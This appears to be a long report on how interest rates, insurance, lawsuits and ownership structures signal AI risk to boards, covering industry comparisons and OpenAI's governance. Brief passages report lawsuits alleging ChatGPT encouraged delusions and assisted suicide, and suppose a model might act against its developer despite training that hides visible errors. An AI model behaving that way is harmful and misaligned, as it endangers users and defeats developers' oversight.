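Interest rates offer a way to look for beliefs about AI in the economy as a whole. People who expect to be much richer in future have less reason to save today, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case lenders become scarcer and interest rates should rise. Chow and colleagues express the idea with a standard formula from economics:

r = ρ + σg.

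Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), and ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, including because they may not live to see it. The growth rate is g, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, annual growth of 2% implies a real rate of 3%, and AI-driven growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%.

To allow for uncertainty, Chow and colleagues then used published forecasts that give advanced AI a 2% to 4% chance of arriving each year, and assumed that it would lead to extinction 15% of the time and otherwise to economic growth of 30% a year. On those assumptions, the 30-year real interest rate should be 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if nobody expected such AI. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that either advanced AI was further off than those forecasts implied or the market was badly wrong.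 An even chance of such AI within five years would have added 13 percentage points to the real interest rate.

The link between growth and interest rates has some support from later work. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists used inflation-linked bonds and forecasters' inflation expectations in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. The link between extinction risk and interest rates is harder to test, and their best evidence comes from individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS therapy raised their life expectancy.

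A board could learn little about the danger of AI from interest rates, even if it interpreted them perfectly. In the essay's model, raising the share of advanced AI scenarios that end in extinction from 0% to 100% increases the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, because the prospect of either a good outcome or extinction raises the rate. A disaster that people expected to survive could lower it by leading them to save more as a precaution. A government bond's yield also reflects expectations for the whole economy, so it can't show which developer is being careless.

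Andrews and Farboodi studied changes in US government bond yields rather than their level. The July 2026 version of their paper covers releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For each release, they measured yields from 30 trading days before to 30 days after. To judge whether the movements could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years.

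Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases when users of the forecasting site Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. Yields did not clearly change around the other 13. The statistical evidence is decent but not overwhelming. After a correction for testing many bonds at once, the result across all the releases is significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, but not for a window of 30. The result for the 17 releases alone is significant for both windows.

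The fall in rates is puzzling, because faster AI progress should raise them if investors expect it to bring either great wealth or disaster. To explain the fall in the simplest economic model, each release would have to lower investors' expectations of growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. The reductions in that estimate add up to 2.9 points over all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these numbers are surprisingly large and that the model's assumptions are implausible.

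Other economists have proposed explanations that don't require pessimism about growth. In a paper by Caleb Maresca (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026), advanced AI pushes the risk-free rate close to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, so households that hold safe bonds may expect to become poorer. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that growth from AI would improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi checked this using the cost of insuring against a US default, but it did not follow the expected pattern.

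The results also depend on which releases are studied. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify them. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the average over all releases was close to zero. Perhaps investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely, but the releases may also have coincided with other news.

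Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, asked whether AI explains why long-run real rates in the United States have risen by about a percentage point since 2020. Their estimates of the long-run rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around each piece of AI news, so the increase must have come at other times. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that bond markets may at last be adjusting to AI spending plans. If so, part of the rise reflects companies' demand for money to build data centers rather than investors' views about AI safety.

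The economists disagree even about whether good news for AI should raise or lower interest rates. Their results are some evidence that investors take AI's effects on the economy seriously, but no board could use them to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### Insurance and lawsuits

Insurance and lawsuits can turn harm to outsiders into a cost that a board will notice. An insurer that has to pay claims has reason to inspect the company and charge more if it finds carelessness. If a developer's premium rose from $20 million to $60 million after an inspection, its directors would have reason to ask management why, even though the extra $40 million would be too small to noticeably affect a trillion-dollar company's share price.

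Insurance premiums stop providing information about AI risk when insurers refuse to cover it. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large US insurers, including WR Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An exclusion may mean that insurers think the risk is high, but it may also mean that they cannot estimate it or that they fear thousands of claims at once from a single faulty model. Developers may still bear some of the cost, because a hospital that can't insure its use of a chatbot may demand that the developer cover any losses, or may buy a safer product instead.

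Lawsuits can signal AI risk even when insurers will not name a price for it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, Tech Policy Press reported. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The company also faces more than a dozen private suits.

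OpenAI has no listed shares, so there is no share price to show how much investors expect the lawsuits to cost. But the lawsuits may still inform its directors, because lawyers can force a company to hand over internal documents that show what managers did not tell the board. However, staff may stop writing down their worries if they expect them to be used in court.

Lawsuits and insurance premiums reveal most about present risks, because nobody can sue over a loss of control that hasn't happened, and insurers have no past cases from which to set a premium for one. Even for present harms the information comes late, since people must be hurt before they can sue and a judgment may take years.

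### The Bank of England's warning

In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI had made the financial system more fragile. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble at one company more likely to spread to others. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the large technology companies that build data centers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds during the year, more than double the 2025 amount. That would be about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with good credit ratings.

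Circular financing makes share prices a less reliable guide to risk. When a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer and the developer spends the money on chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. Investors may then value both companies more highly, although no outside customer has paid for anything. A director who saw both share prices rise might treat them as independent evidence when they partly reflect the same transaction. Opaque borrowing also makes financial signals less reliable, because lenders can't charge for risks they can't see.

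The warning mostly concerns whether AI will earn enough to repay its investors. That is a separate question from whether the models are dangerous, since a developer could go bankrupt without its models hurting anyone, or make large profits while building something dangerous. The Bank also described growing cyber and operational risks, and pointed to recent incidents that showed how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Banks that rely on the same few models could suffer the same failure at the same time. A bank's shareholders have little reason to pay to protect its competitors from such a failure, so bank share prices would probably understate the danger to the financial system.

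## Evidence on ownership and risk from other industries

Frontier AI is too young an industry to show how ownership affects the risk of catastrophe, but economists have studied what happened in several older industries when owners had stronger reasons or more power to pursue profit. Nuclear plants seem to have stayed at least as safe, but banks took more risk and more nursing-home patients died. Much of the difference depends on whether anyone can observe the harm and whether the owners pay for it.

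| Harm | Can outsiders observe it? | Do the owners pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A reactor shuts down unexpectedly | Yes, at once | Yes, through lost sales |
| A nursing home gives poor care | Only partly, since many patients cannot judge it | Seldom |
| A bank takes too much risk | Often only after it fails | Up to the value of their shares |
| A reactor comes closer to a meltdown | Not directly | Only a small part of the damage |

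### Nuclear plants

When US states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies that charged market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared sold and unsold reactors before and after the sales. Safety improved at the sold reactors, although critics had feared that the buyers would neglect it to save money. These reactors had fewer fires, unplanned changes in power and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation.

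The new owners also ran the plants more intensively. Davis and Wolfram found that generation rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year (cited in Hausman 2014). Karney (2019), in *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation*, confirmed the increase with additional years of data.

Hausman's explanation is that a plant earns nothing while a safety problem keeps it closed. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells power for $30 per megawatt-hour more than it costs to run, each day of closure costs the owner $720,000, and a two-month shutdown costs about $43 million before repairs. A utility that could recover its costs through regulated prices stood to lose less from a closure.

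The improvement in safety may be smaller than Hausman estimated. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated her analysis of emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered problems with the data and methods. They found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Neither side found that the sales made reactors less safe, which is still evidence against the critics' prediction.

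Power plants may not need private ownership to become more reliable. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) describes a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate companies with more autonomy. Forced outages fell by 25%, although the states still owned the companies.

None of these studies could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a disaster. She adds that limited liability leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a disaster, and that her result depends on a strong regulator that can close unsafe plants. An owner whose plant will soon shut for good might also skip repairs, because it has few future profits to protect.

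US law limits what owners pay after a nuclear accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, gives older figures in *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)*. Private insurance covered the first $375 million of damage, the owners of other plants then had to contribute up to $111.9 million each, and Congress would decide how to cover the rest. UCS points out that installing equipment to make a meltdown less damaging does not lower an owner's insurance premium. Owners therefore had good business reasons to spend $15 million on emergency backup equipment, which gave them a return, rather than the same amount or less on filters, which did not. A company can thus be careful about shutdowns and still underspend on protecting the people who live nearby.

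The nuclear industry has partly addressed this weakness by monitoring itself. Wolak and Taylor, who compare safety regulation in nuclear power and banking, partly credit the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry-sponsored nonprofit, for the industry's safety record. The institute monitors plants closely and gives operators strong incentives to reduce risk. Shared liability probably helps, because an operator that may have to pay $111.9 million for a competitor's accident has a reason to care how the competitor runs its plant.

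### Banks

Banks lend mostly other people's money, so their owners have the same reason to gamble that Jensen and Meckling described in companies with large debts. In banking, however, taxpayers may share the losses with the bank's creditors. Bank managers may be more cautious than shareholders because they could lose their jobs.

In *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, Laeven and Levine (2009) compared banks in 48 countries and found, as they had expected, that banks took more risk when shareholders had more power over managers. They measured this power by the size of owners' shareholdings. The main weakness of such a comparison is that investors who like risk may choose to buy large stakes in banks that already take a lot of it.

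The study also found that the same regulation can reduce risk at one bank and increase it at another, depending on who owns them. One possible reason is that a dominant owner who must put more of her own money into a bank may push its managers to make riskier loans to restore her return, which scattered shareholders would find harder to do.

Beltratti and Stulz (2012), in *The Credit Crisis around the Globe*, found that banks with more shareholder-friendly boards had significantly lower share returns than other banks during the financial crisis, from July 2007 to December 2008. These banks had been no less risky before the crisis, and they cut their lending more during it. The sample was 164 listed banks in 31 countries, each with more than $50 billion of assets (Stulz 2012).

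Beltratti and Stulz see the result as a challenge to the view that poor governance was a major cause of the crisis. A board acting faithfully for its shareholders can take a risk that looks profitable and still lose their money. The banks with the best returns in 2006 did worse in the crisis, which fits this explanation. But one crisis cannot show whether the boards judged the risks badly or were unlucky. Beltratti and Stulz (2012) also say in *Banks and the Global Credit Crisis* that they did not study why the crisis happened.

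Share returns also leave out losses to people other than shareholders. Government rescues of banks cost as much as 40.7% of a year's national income in Ireland, according to Laeven, an economist then at the International Monetary Fund. Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and colleagues (2018) later linked shareholders' influence more directly to this public cost. They found that shareholder-friendly governance was associated with more risk to both individual banks and the financial system, especially at large banks and in countries with generous government protection for banks.

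Regulators could not easily have identified the safer banks from their share prices. In 2006 the banks that later did better had more volatile shares, after allowing for market-wide movements, and were closer to default by one standard measure. But they had more shareholders' money to absorb losses, with a ratio of tangible equity to assets that was 50% higher.

### Nursing homes and the purpose of nonprofits

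Nursing-home patients are often too ill to compare homes, and most go to one nearby. The government provides about 75% of the average US nursing home's revenue. A home that cuts care may therefore lose little money.

*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) examines what happened when private equity firms bought nursing homes. Such firms typically buy a company with borrowed money, try to raise its profits and sell it within a few years. The data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, of which private equity firms bought 1,674 in 128 deals. The researchers counted deaths among 4.2 million short-stay Medicare patients, during the stay or in the next 90 days.

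In a simple comparison before and after the purchases, deaths rose by about 2%. But the homes had begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the damage. To correct for this, the researchers used how far each patient lived from the nearest facilities. Some people go to a private equity home mainly because it is closer, and distance had no apparent connection with how ill they were. This method put the increase in deaths at 11%, or roughly one extra death for every 60 patients.

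Other changes at the homes support the finding. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. Interest payments rose by more than 200%, and quality fell most at homes with large debts. The published version, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024), kept the 11% estimate. An earlier draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients*, estimated a 10% increase, which implied 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years.

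Not every study agrees. Gupta and colleagues describe research on five chains in Ohio that found little evidence of worse care but did not examine deaths. Another study found that private equity increased nurse staffing at homes facing more competition and reduced it at those facing less. Private equity homes did at least as well as others during the Covid-19 pandemic. The 11% figure is an average, and some patients may have benefited slightly. Private equity firms chose which homes to buy, so the effect might differ at the homes they passed over.

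Gupta and colleagues compared nursing homes owned by private equity firms with other for-profit homes, so their results don't show that nonprofit homes are safer. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave an influential explanation in 1980 of why they might be. He argued that nonprofits arise where buyers cannot judge the quality of what they pay for. Because a nonprofit cannot pay out profits, the people who run it gain less by cheating its customers.

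The economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer formalized the idea in 2001. Suppose the head of a nursing home could secretly save $100 a week on a patient's care, but her conscience would trouble her as much as losing $60. If she owns the home, she gains $40 by cutting the care. If she runs a nonprofit, she cannot keep the money, but she can spend it on a nicer office that is worth only $50 to her. Cutting the care would then leave her $10 worse off, so she doesn't do it. Families who understand this will pay more at the nonprofit, so even an entrepreneur who cares about money may choose to start one.

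The theory only partly supports mission boards at AI developers. It applies well to a hospital that cannot check whether a chatbot's medical advice is reliable and would pay extra for a developer it trusts. But most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers, so developers cannot charge them more for being careful. The theory also depends on a ban on distributing profits. At OpenAI and Anthropic, investors and employees with shares profit when the company does well, even though a foundation or trust chooses most of the directors.

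### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations can also control profit-making companies successfully for decades. They control several large Danish companies, including Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. The economist Steen Thomsen and his colleagues have found that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as other companies, replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer. This is evidence against the view that a company will perform badly unless shareholders can replace its board. However, founders may be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already strong, which would make this form of ownership look better than it is.

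Hansmann and Thomsen also found that companies did better when the foundation's board kept more distance from the company's management. Such a board can judge the managers almost as an outside owner would, whereas foundation directors who also run the company have to judge their own decisions.

The missions of these foundations rarely conflict with profit. The Hershey Trust, which supports a school, holds about 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey and chooses all of the company's directors. As Fried and Reiter explain, the trustees' duty is to keep the school funded, so they would breach that duty if they chose directors who sacrificed profits for other causes. Hershey is also an ordinary Delaware corporation, whose directors must put shareholders first.

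Employees elect some of Novo Nordisk's directors, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the rest. One of the foundation's four objectives is to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research, which it can achieve just by keeping control. The other three are to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. These require money from the company, so the foundation, like the outside investors, wants the company to be profitable.

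Bosch and Patagonia also have owners with a mission, but no outside investors who would lose money if the company put that mission ahead of profit. They show that owners with a mission can run good businesses and plan for the long term. They provide little evidence about what a foundation would do if its mission required the company to withhold its best product.

### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's, the Vermont ice cream maker, is a rare example of a company whose directors could put a social mission above its owner's profits. Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded it in 1978 and tried to combine profit with progressive causes. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought it.

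To win agreement to the sale, Unilever divided control of its new subsidiary between itself and an independent board. Unilever chose the chief executive and had primary responsibility for finance and operations, while the board had primary responsibility for the social mission and for protecting the brand. The board could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity", and it controlled charitable giving. Independent directors, who chose their own successors, held nine of the board's eleven seats, and Unilever filled the other two, although it owned all the shares.

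The arrangement lasted two decades without an open dispute. The directors supported progressive causes through new flavors and social media. By their own account, they also persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. At times, though, relations with Unilever were so bad that the directors considered suing.

The open conflict at Ben & Jerry's concerned Israel. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had sold the company's ice cream under license since the late 1980s, both in Israel and in Israeli-controlled territories beyond its 1967 borders. In July 2020 the board told management to plan to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. Zinger apparently could not comply, because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse sales based on location.

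In July 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced over Unilever's objections that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whom Unilever had appointed, added a promise that the company would stay in Israel through a different arrangement. The directors had not wanted that promise included, and told NBC News that the statement did not represent their position.

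Politicians and investors directed much of their anger at Unilever. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and New York's fund had held $111 million of its shares. Customers organized boycotts, Zinger sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. The activist investor Nelson Peltz, whose fund had begun buying Unilever shares, urged Unilever's chief executive to end Ben & Jerry's boycott and later joined the company's board.

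Fried and Reiter report that Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. It is unclear how much of this loss the boycott caused. Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and a headline that Fried and Reiter cite connected the fall with rising commodity prices. They also mention that Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline they cite linked this to Peltz's arrival and a "GSK debacle", Unilever's failed attempt to buy a healthcare business.

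In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger, a licensee whose contract was about to expire, by giving him the rights to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He now owned the business. The directors had said these sales were inconsistent with the company's values, but their decision led to sales they could not stop.

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022. In a settlement that December, Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. It later agreed to spend $2 million a year on the almonds for at least ten years. Fried and Reiter count such payments among Unilever's costs, but the directors presumably saw them as a partial success. In November 2024 they sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking its promises and blocking their statements about Israel. Unilever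 denied the claims.

In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate listed company, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that removed the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other independent directors. The remaining directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court for permission to challenge the changes.

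Fried and Reiter argue that the directors exceeded their mandate, because the company's historical mission concerned issues such as sustainable farming and its charter called for a "nonpartisan" mission. But one of the charter's stated aims was to "eliminate injustices in our local, national and international communities", which the directors could reasonably have read more broadly. Fried discloses that he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes. The sequence of events is well documented, but the judgment that the directors acted unreasonably calls for more caution.

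### What carries over to AI

The evidence from nuclear plants is encouraging about present risks that cost an AI developer money. If a security breach forces a developer to take its best model offline for a week, the owners lose a week of sales from that model, which gives them a strong reason to prevent another breach. But the owners of a nuclear plant also knew that a regulator could close it. Where no regulator can shut down a model, a developer loses money mainly from failures that its customers notice.

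Fewer ordinary AI incidents may not mean a lower risk of catastrophe. Engineers understand many of the steps by which a failed pump could lead to a meltdown, so they can reasonably treat small faults at a reactor as warnings. Nobody has established a similar connection between everyday chatbot errors and loss of control. Training could remove most of the errors that users notice without changing what a model does when it has an opportunity to act against its developer.

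The evidence from banks and nursing homes supports the worry that boards under profit ownership will tolerate harm to outsiders. Stronger pressure for profit can hurt people who cannot protect themselves, even when the owners break no law. The effect is probably a different size at AI developers, because they are financed and controlled differently. Private equity firms put heavy debt on nursing homes, while AI developers have raised large sums by selling shares and spent heavily on growth. Large shareholders at a bank can push its managers toward risk, but a trust or a founder holds most of the votes for directors at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX.

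These studies also don't directly compare profit boards with mission boards. Most of the reactors that utilities sold were owned by investors before and after the sale, and all the nursing homes in the main study were run for profit. The studies show what happens when profit incentives become stronger, but they don't show that a mission board would do better.

Ben & Jerry's is closer in structure to OpenAI and Anthropic, but its dispute with Unilever is very thin evidence about catastrophic risk. The directors and Unilever disagreed about politics rather than the probability of a disaster, and the company could have reversed its decision a year later without putting anyone's life at risk. An AI board that waits a year might allow irreversible harm, so the case for giving directors strong powers is much better at an AI developer than at an ice cream company.

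The division of power at Ben & Jerry's is more relevant. The directors could dispute the license, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the money and the assets, so it could defeat their decision by transferring the business to Zinger. Guardians at an AI developer could have the same problem if they can halt a model's release but don't control the engineers and computers needed to build it. OpenAI's directors faced this in 2023, when employees quickly threatened to leave and work elsewhere.

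## OpenAI: a company controlled by a nonprofit board

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its strongest power once, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023. The directors had a clear legal right to dismiss him, but they agreed within five days to take him back. OpenAI has since changed its structure, and a committee of the nonprofit's board now has the narrower power to delay or halt a model's release. The committee has formally asked for at least two delays, though outsiders know little about when or why.

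### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit with six directors controlled the whole business. Four of them voted to remove Altman: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. The sixth director, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, resigned the same day.

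Investors could not vote the directors out, and OpenAI's agreement with them put the mission ahead of profit. Some considered suing, but a lawsuit would have taken months. Microsoft could act faster. It already had a license to most of OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power, and by November 20 it had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. The offer made it less risky for employees to threaten to leave, and nearly all of them did, including Sutskever. Many also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

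According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". That could be true if a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity decided its own business was dangerous. But the same engineers would probably have gone on building similar models at Microsoft, under a profit board, so the directors could have destroyed OpenAI without making anyone safer. They gave way, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner lost their seats.

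Many employees were loyal to Altman, and the directors had given them no reason to take the board's side, so their revolt does not show that employees will resist every safety decision that costs them money. A board that held back one model and explained why might meet much less resistance.

### Two explanations for the dismissal

Some people believe the directors acted to protect safety. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

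The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the episode for the new board, reached a different conclusion in March 2024. It blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that they had not acted out of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that they had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and the directors who received it owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back. However, Emmett Shear, who served briefly as interim chief executive and did not owe his position to the settlement, also said that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety.

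If the board dismissed its chief executive over safety, the main lesson is that a mission board needs its own sources of information and some powers short of dismissal. With these, directors who doubted the company's safety reviews could have sent in outside testers or delayed one model. If the cause was a breakdown of trust, the lesson applies to profit boards too, since no board can work with a chief executive it does not believe. Before dismissing one, a board should investigate, line up a successor and talk to the people whose cooperation it will need.

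The two explanations overlap. If a chief executive is evasive, the board of a for-profit company can still check the audited accounts. OpenAI's directors had no comparable check on safety, so Altman's alleged lack of candor would have been a safety problem even if no particular model worried them.

### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and leave it as a separate charity. After pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company agreed to keep the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC). Both attorneys general then agreed, in return for a list of commitments, not to oppose the restructuring, which took effect on October 28, 2025.

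Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The Foundation can also remove them, but Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) cites a charter provision that lets shareholders, by a two-thirds vote, remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months.

Shareholders would have trouble using this provision against the Foundation's wishes. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, so removing a director it supported would take the votes of about 90% of the remaining shares. Microsoft owned 27% after the restructuring, according to Fortune (2026), and everyone else owned 47%, so the vote could not succeed without Microsoft. Even if it did succeed, the Foundation would choose the replacement. This protection will weaken if new share sales dilute the Foundation's stake.

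The memorandum's most unusual rule is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If two more months of testing would cost shareholders $8 billion, directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance that loss against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors could not consider it.

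The rule also applies to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the Foundation's board. A contract with the company gives the SSC the right to approve or reject actions relating to safety and security. The SSC can require precautions, up to halting a release, even if a model meets the company's risk thresholds. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

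The state can enforce these promises in court. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control or a change to the company's mission, it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice and pay for any outside experts the state hires to review the plan. These terms give the public more protection than an ordinary PBC does.

### What the nonprofit lost

The nonprofit gave up a great deal compared with the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. The comparison below follows Not For Private Gain, which campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

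| | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the mission outranks profit | All decisions | Safety and security decisions |
| Control of the business | The nonprofit managed it | The Foundation appoints the directors, and the SSC can halt releases |
| Investors' profits | Capped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's financial stake | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
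| AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit to govern | No special right |

The profit caps limited each investor's return to a multiple of the money invested, and the nonprofit would have received everything above that. For the first investors the multiple was 100, so a $10 million investment could have returned at most $1 billion. OpenAI did not publish the details of the later caps, so outsiders cannot calculate what the nonprofit gave up. Not For Private Gain argues that the new stake and the warrant are unlikely to be worth as much.

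The profit caps probably had little effect on everyday decisions. Microsoft had invested $13.8 billion, and its stake was worth about $135 billion at the restructuring, a little under ten times as much. The caps would have mattered far more if OpenAI had earned a large part of the world's income. An investor who has reached a cap gains nothing from a risky release but could still lose a fortune, so the caps would have made owners more cautious when the company was most powerful. OpenAI justified removing them by saying that it needed much more capital and that investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares.

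The nonprofit also lost its claim to AGI. Microsoft's earlier license did not cover AGI, so the nonprofit could decide that nobody should sell it. Microsoft's rights now include AGI. Because the mission now comes first only on safety and security, the company's directors can weigh profit against it in other decisions, such as which laws to lobby for.

Critics often add that OpenAI removed safety from its mission. Fortune found that the nonprofit had changed the mission statement in its tax filings six times in nine years, and that the 2025 filing no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI replied that it had rephrased the mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" and planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The change has less legal effect than it seems, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. Delaware News describes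 that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation is supposed to supervise the company, but after the restructuring all but one of its directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC. The memorandum required the Foundation to have a second director without a seat on that board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models from human feedback and later worked on AI standards for the US government. The Foundation announced that he would join the SSC and attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

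According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board as well. For the Foundation to remove a company director, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four more votes for a majority, all from people who sit on the company's board.

Directors who sit on both boards attend the company's meetings, so they know far more about its plans than a separate board would. The directors of 2023 complained of knowing too little. But overlap also removes the distance from management that seems to have helped foundation-owned companies in Denmark. As a remedy, the memorandum provides for these directors to receive annual training in their separate duties, and the company's own compliance chief helps to provide it.

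Outside business interests add to the problem. *OpenAI Report Card* cites court filings showing that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that do business with OpenAI. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the restructuring. David Vélez and Robin Vince, bank executives who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are OpenAI customers.

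A customer or supplier may want OpenAI's next model to arrive on time, although these interests do not prove that OpenAI got a bad deal or that any director neglected safety. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent and lets the company's board decide whether a relationship could compromise a director's judgment. If independence means only not being employed by OpenAI, Altman is the only director who is not independent.

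### What counts as safety and security

The attorneys general did not define "safety and security issues", although the mission's priority over profit depends on the phrase. It plainly covers whether to release a model that could help to build a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it covers the amount of computing power safety researchers receive, a military contract, or a price cut that would force rivals to hurry.

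The memorandum partly answers the question, because the mission-only rule covers all the SSC's own actions and decisions. The committee can therefore bring a disputed matter under the rule by taking it up. The company might object that the matter lies outside the committee's approval right. Outsiders could not judge who was correct without seeing the contract that creates the right and the September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority. Both are secret, and Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked OpenAI to publish them.

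The mission-only rule also binds only directors and SSC members. Engineers and managers decide every day whether a test is safe to continue, and many of them own shares. If they don't report a problem, the directors can't apply the rule to it.

The SSC's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the Foundation had any staff to help them. The Foundation also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman* that the company "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The researchers do work at the company, but this description leaves out the nonprofit's power to overrule the company on safety.

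The Foundation has the power to fix this. The company must give it, free of charge, the staff, research and model access it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement. A committee with ten full-time engineers could read test results itself instead of relying on a summary from the people whose work it is reviewing. If the SSC still has no such staff, the Foundation's directors bear much of the responsibility.

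### A foundation that depends on OpenAI's success

The Foundation had about $167 billion at the end of 2025, mostly in OpenAI shares. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued its stake at close to $200 billion. In March, the Foundation had announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on jobs, communities, curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, according to OpenAI. A delay that cut the company's value by $8 billion would reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by about $2 billion, twice the minimum it planned to spend that year.

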